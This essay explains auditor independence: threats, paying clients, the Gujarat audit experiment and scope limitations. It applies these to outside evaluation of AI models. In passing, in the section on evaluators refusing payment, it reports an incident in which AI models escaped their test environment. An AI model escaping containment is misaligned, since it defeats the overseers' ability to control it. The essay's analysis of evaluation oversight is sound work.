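# Auditor independence when the audited party shapes the audit, and how it applies to examining AI systems

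## What an audit is and why independence matters

In an audit, someone with no stake in the result checks a claim for people who cannot check it themselves. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, but auditors also examine greenhouse gas figures, hiring procedures and computer systems. An audit is useful only if the auditor is independent, meaning free from influences that would bias the conclusion. Independence is hard to maintain because the audited party (the organisation whose statements, systems or conduct the auditor examines) usually holds the records and often picks and pays the auditor. Outside examiners of artificial intelligence (AI) face a more severe version of this problem, because the companies that build the most capable systems largely decide who may test them before release, for how long and with what access.

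Accountants have worked out the rules in the most detail. For subjects other than past accounts, an international reference text is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published with a general framework. It uses "assurance" as the umbrella term. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in a piece of information. An audit of a company's accounts is one kind of assurance.

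### Parties, criteria and evidence

A dairy that supplies a supermarket states that its cold store stayed at or below 4 °C all year. The supermarket cannot post someone in the cold store, so an inspector examines the claim. The dairy is the responsible party, the inspector is the auditor, and the supermarket is the intended user, who will act on the report. IAASB requires all three. The dairy may also read the report, but it cannot ordinarily be the only intended user, and the auditor cannot be the responsible party or an intended user. The three parties need not come from three different organisations. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of a company whose board wants assurance about operations that the company's own managers run.

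The dairy may also hire the inspector. The IAASB expressly allows the responsible party to be the "engaging party", the party that agrees the terms of the work, so a fee from the audited party does not by itself disqualify an audit.

The work can take two forms. In an attestation engagement, the dairy measures its own temperatures and the inspector checks the resulting statement. In a direct engagement, the inspector measures the temperatures and reports them. Both require criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject. IAASB rules out vague expectations, so "cold enough" would not qualify, but "at or below 4 °C on the warmest shelf, read every ten minutes" might. Good criteria are relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable, meaning that different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent answers. Users must also be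 able to find out what the criteria were, because the choice of benchmark can determine the result. In IAASB's example of customer satisfaction, one company might count the complaints it resolved and another might count repeat purchases, and these measures could lead to different verdicts on the same shop.

More evidence may not make up for poor quality, just as taking more readings from a faulty thermometer does not correct the fault. The IAASB offers some rules of thumb for judging reliability, all with exceptions. Evidence from outside the audited party is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and internal evidence is more reliable when the controls over it work. Direct observation by the auditor is better than someone else's account, and a record made at the time is better than a later recollection. Consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily provides more assurance than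 evidence from any one of them alone. Auditors may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it, but they must stay sceptical even if they trust the people who supplied it.

An error counts only if it is material, meaning that it could reasonably be expected to influence the users' decisions. Two minutes at 4.5 °C while someone held the door open would probably not change what the supermarket buys, but a night at 9 °C would. The threshold depends on what the supermarket needs, not on what is convenient for the dairy or the inspector.

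An engagement can give reasonable or limited assurance, depending on how sure the auditor must be. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of passing a materially false statement acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the store complied." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the store did not comply." A hurried reader can easily mistake the negative form for the positive one. The materiality threshold is the same for both, but the auditor is less likely to find material errors in a limited engagement. The IAASB does not let an auditor relabel an engagement as limited just because they cannot get the evidence for reasonable assurance.

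Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. It also ordinarily doesn't extend past the period examined, so an inspector who found the store cold last year has reached no conclusion about next year.

### Independence of mind and in appearance

The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants splits independence into two parts (IESBA, 2025). Independence of mind means that an auditor can reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This imagined third party need not be an accountant, but weighs all the relevant facts that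 the auditor knows or could reasonably be expected to know, so a rumour or a bad first impression is not enough to fail the test.

An auditor needs both independence of mind and independence in appearance, because having one does not guarantee the other. Suppose the inspector's sister owns a third of the dairy. The inspector may be scrupulous, and every reading in the report may be right, but the supermarket has no way to know whether the inspector was impartial. A report that its users have no good grounds to trust fails its purpose, however accurate it is. An inspector with no ties to anyone can still be timid or too ready to accept the manager's explanations, and disclosing that there are no conflicts of interest will not correct wrong temperature readings. The auditor's own word is not enough either. IESBA warns that bias may be unconscious, so an auditor who sincerely reports having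 an open mind may be mistaken.

### Four different problems

Critics who call an audit "not independent" may mean any of four different faults. The dairy example illustrates them one at a time.

The inspector may have a reason to be lenient. Suppose the inspector's firm also installs refrigeration and hopes to win the dairy's next contract. The inspector could then benefit from judging a borderline record leniently, even though the manager has hidden nothing and asked for nothing, and the thermometers are accurate. This is a conflict of interest, which is an interest or relationship that gives the auditor a reason to reach a conclusion other than the one the evidence supports. Such conflicts are one source of the threats to independence, which IESBA sorts into five categories.

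Without the contract, the inspector wants nothing from the dairy. But if the dairy refuses to open one of its three cold rooms, the inspector cannot get readings from that room, however hard they work. This is a scope limitation, which is anything that prevents the auditor from obtaining evidence needed for the conclusion. It can happen without bad behaviour, for example if a flood destroys the records. In either case, if the missing evidence leaves too much risk of a wrong answer, the IAASB forbids the auditor to issue a clean conclusion.

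Or the inspector sees every room, finds that one of them reached 9 °C on four nights, and writes that in the report. The manager calls to ask whether the sentence could move to an appendix, and mentions that the dairy has not yet decided whether to release the report. Here the evidence is complete and the problem is influence, meaning pressure on the auditor or on the text. A manager's call can also improve the report, for example by pointing out that the inspector has misread a date.

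The last case is dependence, in which the inspector honestly reaches a wrong conclusion because the evidence or the instrument came from the audited party and nobody tested it. Here the inspector has no ties to the dairy, full access and no calls from the manager, but takes every reading from the dairy's own temperature logger, which reads two degrees low. The manager may not know about the error.

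These problems should be kept separate because each needs its own remedy. A new inspector would have no refrigeration contract to protect but would still face the locked room. A second thermometer would make up for the bad logger but wouldn't stop the manager from telephoning. The problems also make each other worse, since an inspector who wants next year's contract is less likely to insist on getting the key.

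The accountants' rulebooks make a similar division. IESBA says objectivity can be compromised by bias, conflict of interest, and undue influence of, or undue reliance on, people, organisations or technology. That covers the contract, the telephone call and, at least in part, the logger. The locked room falls mainly under IAASB's rules on evidence. An auditor can therefore obey the whole ethics code and still not have enough evidence to support a conclusion.

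### Outside examination of AI systems

In an AI audit, the audited party is usually the developer, the company that builds and trains the system. The developer trains a model, which is a very large set of numbers (called weights) that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as text. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to carry out a task. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer.

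An evaluator is any outside person or body that examines an AI system or its developer. To test an agent, an evaluator needs a harness, which is software that sets the tasks, supplies the tools and records what happens. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a transcript as the record of one attempt, including the outputs, tool uses, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the attempt ends. For example, a transcript may end with a message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. It matters who built the harness because the evaluator relies on it roughly as the inspector relies on the thermometer and logger.

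Evaluators commonly test AI models through an application programming interface (API). The developer runs the model on computers it controls, and the evaluator sends inputs over the internet and receives outputs. An evaluator with only API access can question the model at length but cannot inspect its weights, and sees only as much of the model's process as the developer chooses to return.

In a typical evaluation before release, researchers put questions or scenarios to the AI system and analyse its responses, according to NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for instance, and others look for troubling conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Some evaluators also review the company's safety procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, asks for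 a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will get. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but has no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

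Evaluators have little time for all this. NPR found that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating OpenAI's Astra model, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped write, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, lists three ways developers use outside assessors. An assessor may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or by reviewing the method and reasoning, test the same safety claims with different methods, or just provide expertise or additional staff. In accounting terms, confirmation resembles an attestation engagement, and testing with different methods is closer to a direct engagement. Providing expertise or staff is more like consulting, which the IAASB does not count as assurance.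 The statement "third parties tested the model" could refer to any of the three.

Few of these evaluations claim to be audits. The Frontier Model Forum put "broader AI auditing practices" outside the scope of its report and noted that prescribed standards did not exist. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous verification of a developer's claims and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They write that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it typically does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice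 at the lowest.

IAASB tells practitioners not to use "audit", "assurance" or "review" inappropriately for work that is not an assurance engagement. An evaluator who avoids the word "audit" is therefore doing what accountants would want, and it would be unfair to fault them for breaching a standard they never claimed to meet. The standards could apply in principle. IAASB mentions the fitness for purpose of a software package as a possible subject, and practitioners who are not accountants may claim compliance if they accept ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. Criteria are probably the first obstacle, because "safe", like "cold enough", is too vague to serve as a benchmark. For now, audit standards apply to most AI evaluations only by analogy. Evaluators are not bound by the duties in those standards, but the reasoning behind the duties is still relevant,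 because a report based on an untested logger can mislead its reader whether or not it is called an audit.

The exception is where a law requires an audit. In September 2026 the heads of six large AI companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR reported that no law yet required third-party evaluations. California signed two laws that month on who may audit AI, but they do not require developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

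Illinois has gone further. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the auditor to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The accountants' rules, or something close to them, would then apply directly to audits of AI developers. The auditor would assess the developer's compliance with the Act, including compliance with the developer's own published safety framework, and the internal controls behind it. The bill does not require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the model is safe.

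## Conflicts of interest and how they bias an examination

Under the Illinois Act, large developers will hire the auditors who check them. Accounting works the same way. IESBA's ethics rules require accountants to identify ties to a client that could bias their judgment and to address the ones that are too strong, but not to cut every tie.

### Threats and safeguards

The current rules are in the 2025 edition of IESBA's code, which the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA, 2026) reprints. IESBA has also approved revisions on outside experts and sustainability reporting that take effect in December 2026 (IESBA, *Now Available*, 2025).

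An accountant first identifies threats to independence, then judges whether each is at an acceptable level, using the test of the reasonable and informed third party. If a threat is too serious, the accountant can remove the circumstance that creates it, apply a safeguard, or decline or end the work. The inspector's sister, who owns a third of the dairy, could sell her shares, or the inspection firm could send somebody else. If neither is possible and no other safeguard is strong enough, the firm has to turn the job down. Accountants must also consider the combined effect of several threats, and reassess them when the facts change.

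IESBA defines a safeguard as an action the accountant takes that effectively reduces the threat. Disclosure alone seems to fall short of that, because it lets readers discount a report but doesn't change the auditor's incentive. Outside conditions, such as a complaints system or a professional body that can discipline members, are not safeguards in this sense, though accountants may consider them when judging how serious a threat is. AI evaluators have few such conditions so far.

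A self-interest threat, the first of IESBA's five categories, arises when a financial or other interest could sway the accountant. An evaluator might face this threat if it earned most of its income from the developer it was testing. A self-review threat is the risk that someone will not properly judge work that they or their organisation produced. An evaluator would face this threat if it helped a developer build a filter against questions about biological weapons and later tested the same filter. An advocacy threat arises when an accountant promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. An evaluator might tell legislators on a developer's behalf that a model is safe, and then have to examine that model.

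A familiarity threat comes from a long or close relationship that makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. NPR reported that Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had disclosed close personal relationships between AI company staff and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations. In an intimidation threat, actual or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively. A developer could create one by hinting that the evaluator would lose early access to the next model if its report were harsh.

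Auditors of US government programmes use a different list of threats, set out in the Yellow Book, the Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). The 2024 revision covers financial audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2025. GAO's *Independence* lists seven categories. Self-interest, self-review and familiarity also appear by name on IESBA's list, and the other four are undue influence, structural threats, bias and management participation. GAO has no separate category for advocacy or intimidation, so its list is not IESBA's five threats plus two more, as people sometimes describe it.

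Undue influence means pressure from outside the audit organisation. It includes threats to replace the auditor, which IESBA would call intimidation, and milder interference, such as an unreasonable time limit. SecureBio's four business days with OpenAI's Astra model might qualify. A structural threat comes from the auditor's place within government. A state AI-testing team would face one if it had to examine a system its own department had built.

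GAO's bias threat comes from an auditor's convictions, which can work against the audited party as well as for it. An evaluator who is certain that advanced AI will end in catastrophe may read an ambiguous result too harshly, and one who dismisses that worry may read it too kindly. The management participation threat arises when an auditor takes over decisions that belong to the audited party. If a developer let an outside evaluator vote on whether to release a model, the evaluator would afterwards be examining a decision it had helped to make.

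GAO also has a rule for threats to independence that auditors discover after publishing a report. If the threat would have changed the report, they should tell the known users and replace any copy on their website with a notice of its removal. AI evaluators often publish on their own websites, so they could easily adopt this rule.

### Why a paying client may get a lenient report

The fee is the hardest tie to judge, because accountants treat it as normal. Critics argue that an auditor whom the audited party chooses and pays will tend to favour that party, even if the fee is the same whatever the auditor concludes. The argument rests on five premises:

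1. The audited party gains from a favourable report.
2. It chooses the auditor, and can choose a different one next time.
3. It can tell, at least roughly, which auditors are lenient.
4. Auditors have room to be lenient, because the work calls for judgment or because hardly anyone checks it.
5. Future business is worth more to auditors than what they risk by issuing a report that is too kind.

If all of these hold, reports will lean towards the client. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), auditors in such markets profit from a reputation for leniency because clients shop around. This can happen without any individual auditor changing a conclusion. If some dairy inspectors are strict by temperament and others lenient, and dairies keep hiring the lenient ones, the strict inspectors will run out of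 work and the average inspection will become more lenient.

The audited party may not always want a favourable report. AI developers use evaluations to find and fix faults before release, and a fault that an evaluator misses may embarrass the company later. But a developer can want a candid report in private and a gentle one in public, so this objection is strongest for work that nobody outside the company will read.

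The usual objection is that a report from an auditor with a reputation for being soft convinces nobody, so a client who needs to convince people should pay for a strict one. This works if readers can tell strict auditors from soft ones and the client cares what readers believe. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives better incentives where a few large auditors dominate a market. But they think recent US history shows that even very concentrated markets do not reliably produce honest reports without regulatory oversight.

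The best-known failure is that of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Andersen had a great deal of reputation to lose, but that risk did not deter it. This is only one case, though, and because Andersen sold Enron advice as well as audits, the case can't show how an auditor with only an audit fee at stake would have behaved. US lawmakers responded mainly to the conflict created by selling advice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and put auditors under a new oversight body, but companies still chose and paid their auditors.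 Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had asked for compulsory rotation of auditors, but lawmakers did not require it.

Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison. In a 2011 study summarised by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia looked at companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with the prospect of future fees affecting judgment, although the agencies may also differ in other ways.

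Liability, which defenders of the present system also cite as a safeguard against leniency, does little to deter auditors if nobody is likely to discover a false report or act on it. This is true even if the penalty is severe, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

The remaining defence is professional ethics, since most auditors are honest and their code forbids them to let a conflict of interest compromise their judgment. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein challenged this defence in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), as did Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). According to Duflo and colleagues, they argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. IESBA's list of biases suggests how this could happen. It includes confirmation bias, the tendency to give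 more weight to information that supports existing beliefs. An auditor who likes the client and expects the accounts to be sound may accept a weak explanation for an odd figure without noticing that they would have expected a better one from a stranger. As remedies, IESBA suggests training, expert advice and consulting other people.

If the bias is unconscious, rules against dishonesty and penalties for fraud will not prevent all of it. But "impossible" is a strong word. If auditors really could not be impartial about a client, changing who hires them and how they are paid might make little difference to their reports. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this.

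### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. For the plants in the study, a private firm visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

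Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, covering the audits for 2009 and 2010. They assigned about half the plants at random to a new system, and the rest went on hiring and paying auditors as before. The new system changed several things:

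- **Assignment.** The researchers allocated auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the one it got.
- **Pay.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges revisited plants unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
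- **Incentives.** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to a sample of plants still under the old system. The researchers had not warned the auditors there, so these visits showed how accurate ordinary audits were.

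The auditors' reports under the old system were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Misreading an ambiguous instrument is unlikely to produce this pattern, and the researchers concluded that auditors were making up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

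Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Attracting better auditors does not fully explain the change, because firms that worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new one. Some misreporting continued. For particulate matter, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

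Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator saved its severest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

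The experiment cannot show whether ending payment by the client would be enough to make auditors honest, because random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began a year later, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without monitoring, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant.

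The experiment strongly supports the argument about paying clients in one market. It also shows that penalties on paper and a professional certificate can fail to keep auditors honest. It is weaker evidence about unconscious bias, because auditors who invent readings presumably know what they are doing. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so reform could evidently correct most of the distortion in Gujarat. The experiment doesn't show whether better incentives would also help a conscientious auditor who merely likes the client. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other sectors, and AI is a very different one. Gujarat's auditors had a number to measure and a legal limit to compare it with, whereas judging whether a model's conduct is worrying leaves more room for honest disagreement and for leniency that nobody could prove.

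### What AI evaluators stand to gain or lose

AI evaluators have more varied financial ties than an auditor paid by the plant it inspects. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR relies on donations and, according to NPR, does not take payment from AI companies or their employees. Vals AI, a startup that builds tests of how well models do the work of particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. As a for-profit company, it will eventually need paying customers, but investors' money may let it be choosier about them. These sums are small next to the tens of billions the leading developers have raised, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

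Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. In September 2026 it announced that it would embed employees of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was important and urgent, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

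The two jobs sit in different parts of Accenture, but that would not help under the Yellow Book, because GAO counts offices and affiliates under common control as one audit organisation. IESBA likewise requires every firm in an accounting network to be independent of the other firms' audit clients. Neither rule binds Accenture here unless it presents the work as an audit under those standards. Even so, everyone involved can see that a critical report from Faculty could put Accenture's other business with Anthropic at risk.

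An evaluator can feel this pressure even if auditing is its only business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether it will stop getting work. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license evaluators. He warned that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour. Both were predicting the effect of incentives, and neither accused a particular evaluator of yielding to them.

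Past employment can also tie an auditor to the audited party. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a researcher at OpenAI for three years before leaving in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used to run OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). GAO would see a self-review threat if an audit team member had recently held a job at the audited party with significant influence over the subject of the audit. The threat is limited to recent jobs because someone who left years ago is no longer judging their own work. Former employees also don't always favor their old employer. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and a developer might worry that an evaluator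 with that history would be biased against it.

Owning shares in the audited company is a more obvious conflict. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators may recruit from AI companies, whose staff often receive part of their pay in equity that they usually cannot sell for some time. A former employee could therefore examine a company while still owning part of it. Accountants would keep that person off the team until they no longer owned the shares. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have examined. GAO counts the start of employment negotiations with the audited party as a self-interest threat, but it is hard to write a rule that covers an evaluator who only hopes for a future offer.

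Staffing the field without such ties would be hard. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the UK safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they examine. A team with no connections to AI companies might be independent and still miss important problems. METR says that under its conflict-of-interest policy, it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

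Some AI evaluators have reasons to be lenient, which already counts against their independence in appearance, though this does not show that they have been lenient. In Gujarat, a second set of readings established whether auditors had been. But when only one outside group has access to an unreleased model, nobody else outside the company can repeat its work.

### When the evaluator refuses payment

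METR seems to have gone further than most in avoiding payment from the companies it examines. It said it took no payment from OpenAI for its part in a 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. But METR acknowledges that several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have given it model access and free usage for evaluations, research and engineering. According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

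IESBA's definition of a self-interest threat covers "a financial or other interest", so free computing and early access could count even though the developer pays the evaluator no money. The five premises about paying clients also hold when the developer provides access instead of payment. The developer still gains from a favourable report, it chooses which evaluators get access and can choose differently next time, and the evaluator wants access again.

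Refusing payment from developers still helps. An evaluator funded by donations can publish a harsh report and still pay its staff the next month. It can keep studying models that are already on sale, and some of its donors may value such a report. A well-known evaluator also has some leverage, because people would question a developer that dropped it right after a critical report.

Access is harder to replace than money. An evaluator that gives up one company's fee can look for a grant elsewhere, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Developers have legitimate reasons to turn evaluators away, such as security, lack of staff time or doubts about competence, but outsiders may be unable to tell such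 a refusal from a punishment. An evaluator may therefore withhold criticism without being threatened, and IESBA's definition of intimidation includes pressure that is only perceived.

Duflo and colleagues also argued that if their reform had paid Gujarat's auditors from a central fund but let the plants keep choosing them, the plants would still have had a reason to shop for a favourable auditor. A donor-funded evaluator that depends on a developer's invitation is in much the same position, because the developer decides whether it can examine the next unreleased model, even though donors pay its salaries.

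## Scope limitations and what an auditor must do about them

A developer that decides who may test its unreleased model also decides how much of the model they can see. An evaluator with no financial ties to the developer can still lack the evidence for a conclusion, like the dairy inspector who could not get into the third cold room. The main accounting rule on missing evidence is International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705, which sets out what the auditor of a company's accounts must do and write. The international text, IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, has applied since December 2016. The Irish audit regulator's new edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), has the same steps.

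A scope limitation can have three sources. The first is circumstances beyond the company's control, such as a fire that destroys its accounting records or a government that seizes them. The second is the nature or timing of the auditor's work. For example, an auditor who starts in February cannot watch staff count the stock on the previous 31 December. The third is management, which may keep the auditor away from the stock count or refuse to let the auditor ask customers what they owe.

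If an auditor cannot carry out one test but can get the evidence from another, the scope of the audit is not limited. An auditor who missed the December stock count, for example, might count the stock in February and work backwards through the sales and deliveries since then.

### What the auditor must do

If management imposes a limitation after the auditor has accepted the work, and it looks likely to affect the opinion, IAASB requires these steps:

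1. Ask management to remove the limitation.
2. If management refuses, tell "those charged with governance", usually the board or its audit committee. This step falls away if they all help to manage the company themselves.
3. Look for another way to get the evidence.
4. If there is none, judge what errors could have gone undetected. If they could be material but not pervasive, give a qualified opinion, which holds except for a stated matter.
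5. If they could be both material and pervasive, withdraw from the audit. If withdrawal is impractical or illegal, issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor could not get enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

The choice between the last two steps depends on whether the possible errors are "pervasive". They are pervasive if they extend beyond particular items in the accounts, or if they affect only one item that could be a substantial proportion of the whole. Errors in the explanatory notes are pervasive if the notes are fundamental to understanding the accounts.

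A disclaimer does not accuse the company of anything. An auditor who has the evidence, and finds that the accounts are wrong in a pervasive way, must give an adverse opinion instead. The US rule, PCAOB's *AS 3105*, expressly tells auditors not to use a disclaimer when they believe the accounts contain material errors. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is the oversight body that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created.)

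Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors found that would have changed the opinion. An auditor who has nearly finished may complete as much of the audit as possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the limitation, and then withdraw. In Ireland, a departing auditor must generally notify IAASA within a month and give the reason.

A different standard, ISA 210, covers limitations that management proposes before the work begins. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 210 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) requires management to agree to give the auditor all relevant information it knows of, anything else the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to staff who may have evidence. Without that agreement, the auditor must turn the job down unless the law requires them to take it. The same applies if the proposed terms contain a limitation that the auditor believes would result in a disclaimer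 of opinion. A company therefore can't announce an audit after setting terms that make an opinion impossible.

The company also can't easily change the terms of the audit halfway through. In IAASA's example, the auditor can't get enough evidence about what customers owe, and the company asks to convert the audit into a review, which gives less assurance, to avoid a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. IAASA does not consider that a reasonable justification. If management then stops the original audit, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows and determine whether they must tell the owners or a regulator.

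The law often supports company auditors as well. In Australia, it requires company officers to give the auditor access to the books, and the country's auditing standards board, the AUASB, warns that management may break that law by restricting the audit.

### The locked warehouse

Suppose a furniture wholesaler has assets of £100 million, a yearly profit of £20 million and five warehouses. Its auditor decides that an error of £1 million would be material. Just before the year-end count, management bars the auditor from the northern warehouse, where the company's records show £4 million of stock.

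The auditor asks management to lift the ban, and management refuses. The auditor tells the audit committee, which does nothing, and then tries to check the stock in other ways. There are delivery notes, but the warehouse's own staff wrote them, and little of the stock has sold since, so there are few customer payments to trace. The auditor cannot rule out that the building is empty. If it is, the accounts overstate both assets and profit by £4 million. That is well above the materiality threshold, but it affects only a few lines and a small share of the total, so the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion. The report might read:

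> Except for the possible effects of the matter described below, in our opinion the accounts give a true and fair view. Management did not allow us into the northern warehouse, where the company records stock of £4 million. We could not check this figure by other means, so we do not know whether it needs correcting.

Now suppose the northern warehouse holds £70 million of stock. The missing evidence still concerns a single item, but that item is most of the company, so the possible error is pervasive. The auditor should withdraw or, if that is not possible, write something like this:

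> We were engaged to audit the company's accounts, but we do not express an opinion on them. Management barred us from the warehouse that holds £70 million of the company's £100 million of recorded assets, and we found no other way to check the stock there.

One of IAASA's sample reports covers a similar case, in which the auditor disclaims an opinion because they could not examine one joint venture worth more than 90% of the company's net assets. In the £70 million case, IAASB forbids the auditor from softening the disclaimer with a clean opinion on the other four warehouses, because that would contradict it. PCAOB also tells auditors not to list the tests they did carry out, since a long list could distract readers from the lack of an opinion.

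The standard gives no percentage at which a possible error becomes pervasive, and auditors could reasonably disagree about a warehouse with £30 million of stock. Profit matters too, not just the share of assets. If the wholesaler had made a profit of only £5 million, an empty northern warehouse would wipe out most of it, and the auditor might treat even a possible error of £4 million as pervasive. If the warehouse held just £500,000 of stock, the auditor could probably give a clean opinion, but would want to know why management kept people out, because a restriction imposed by management can change the auditor's view of the risk of fraud.

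The US rule is stricter when the client causes the problem. If a client's restrictions significantly limit the audit, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. A US auditor barred from the £4 million warehouse would have to ask whether the ban significantly limited the audit, as well as how large the error could be. The PCAOB also rejects the phrase "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception has to be about what may be wrong with the accounts. A lender who read only that the auditor was not allowed into a warehouse might not realise that the stock figure may be wrong.
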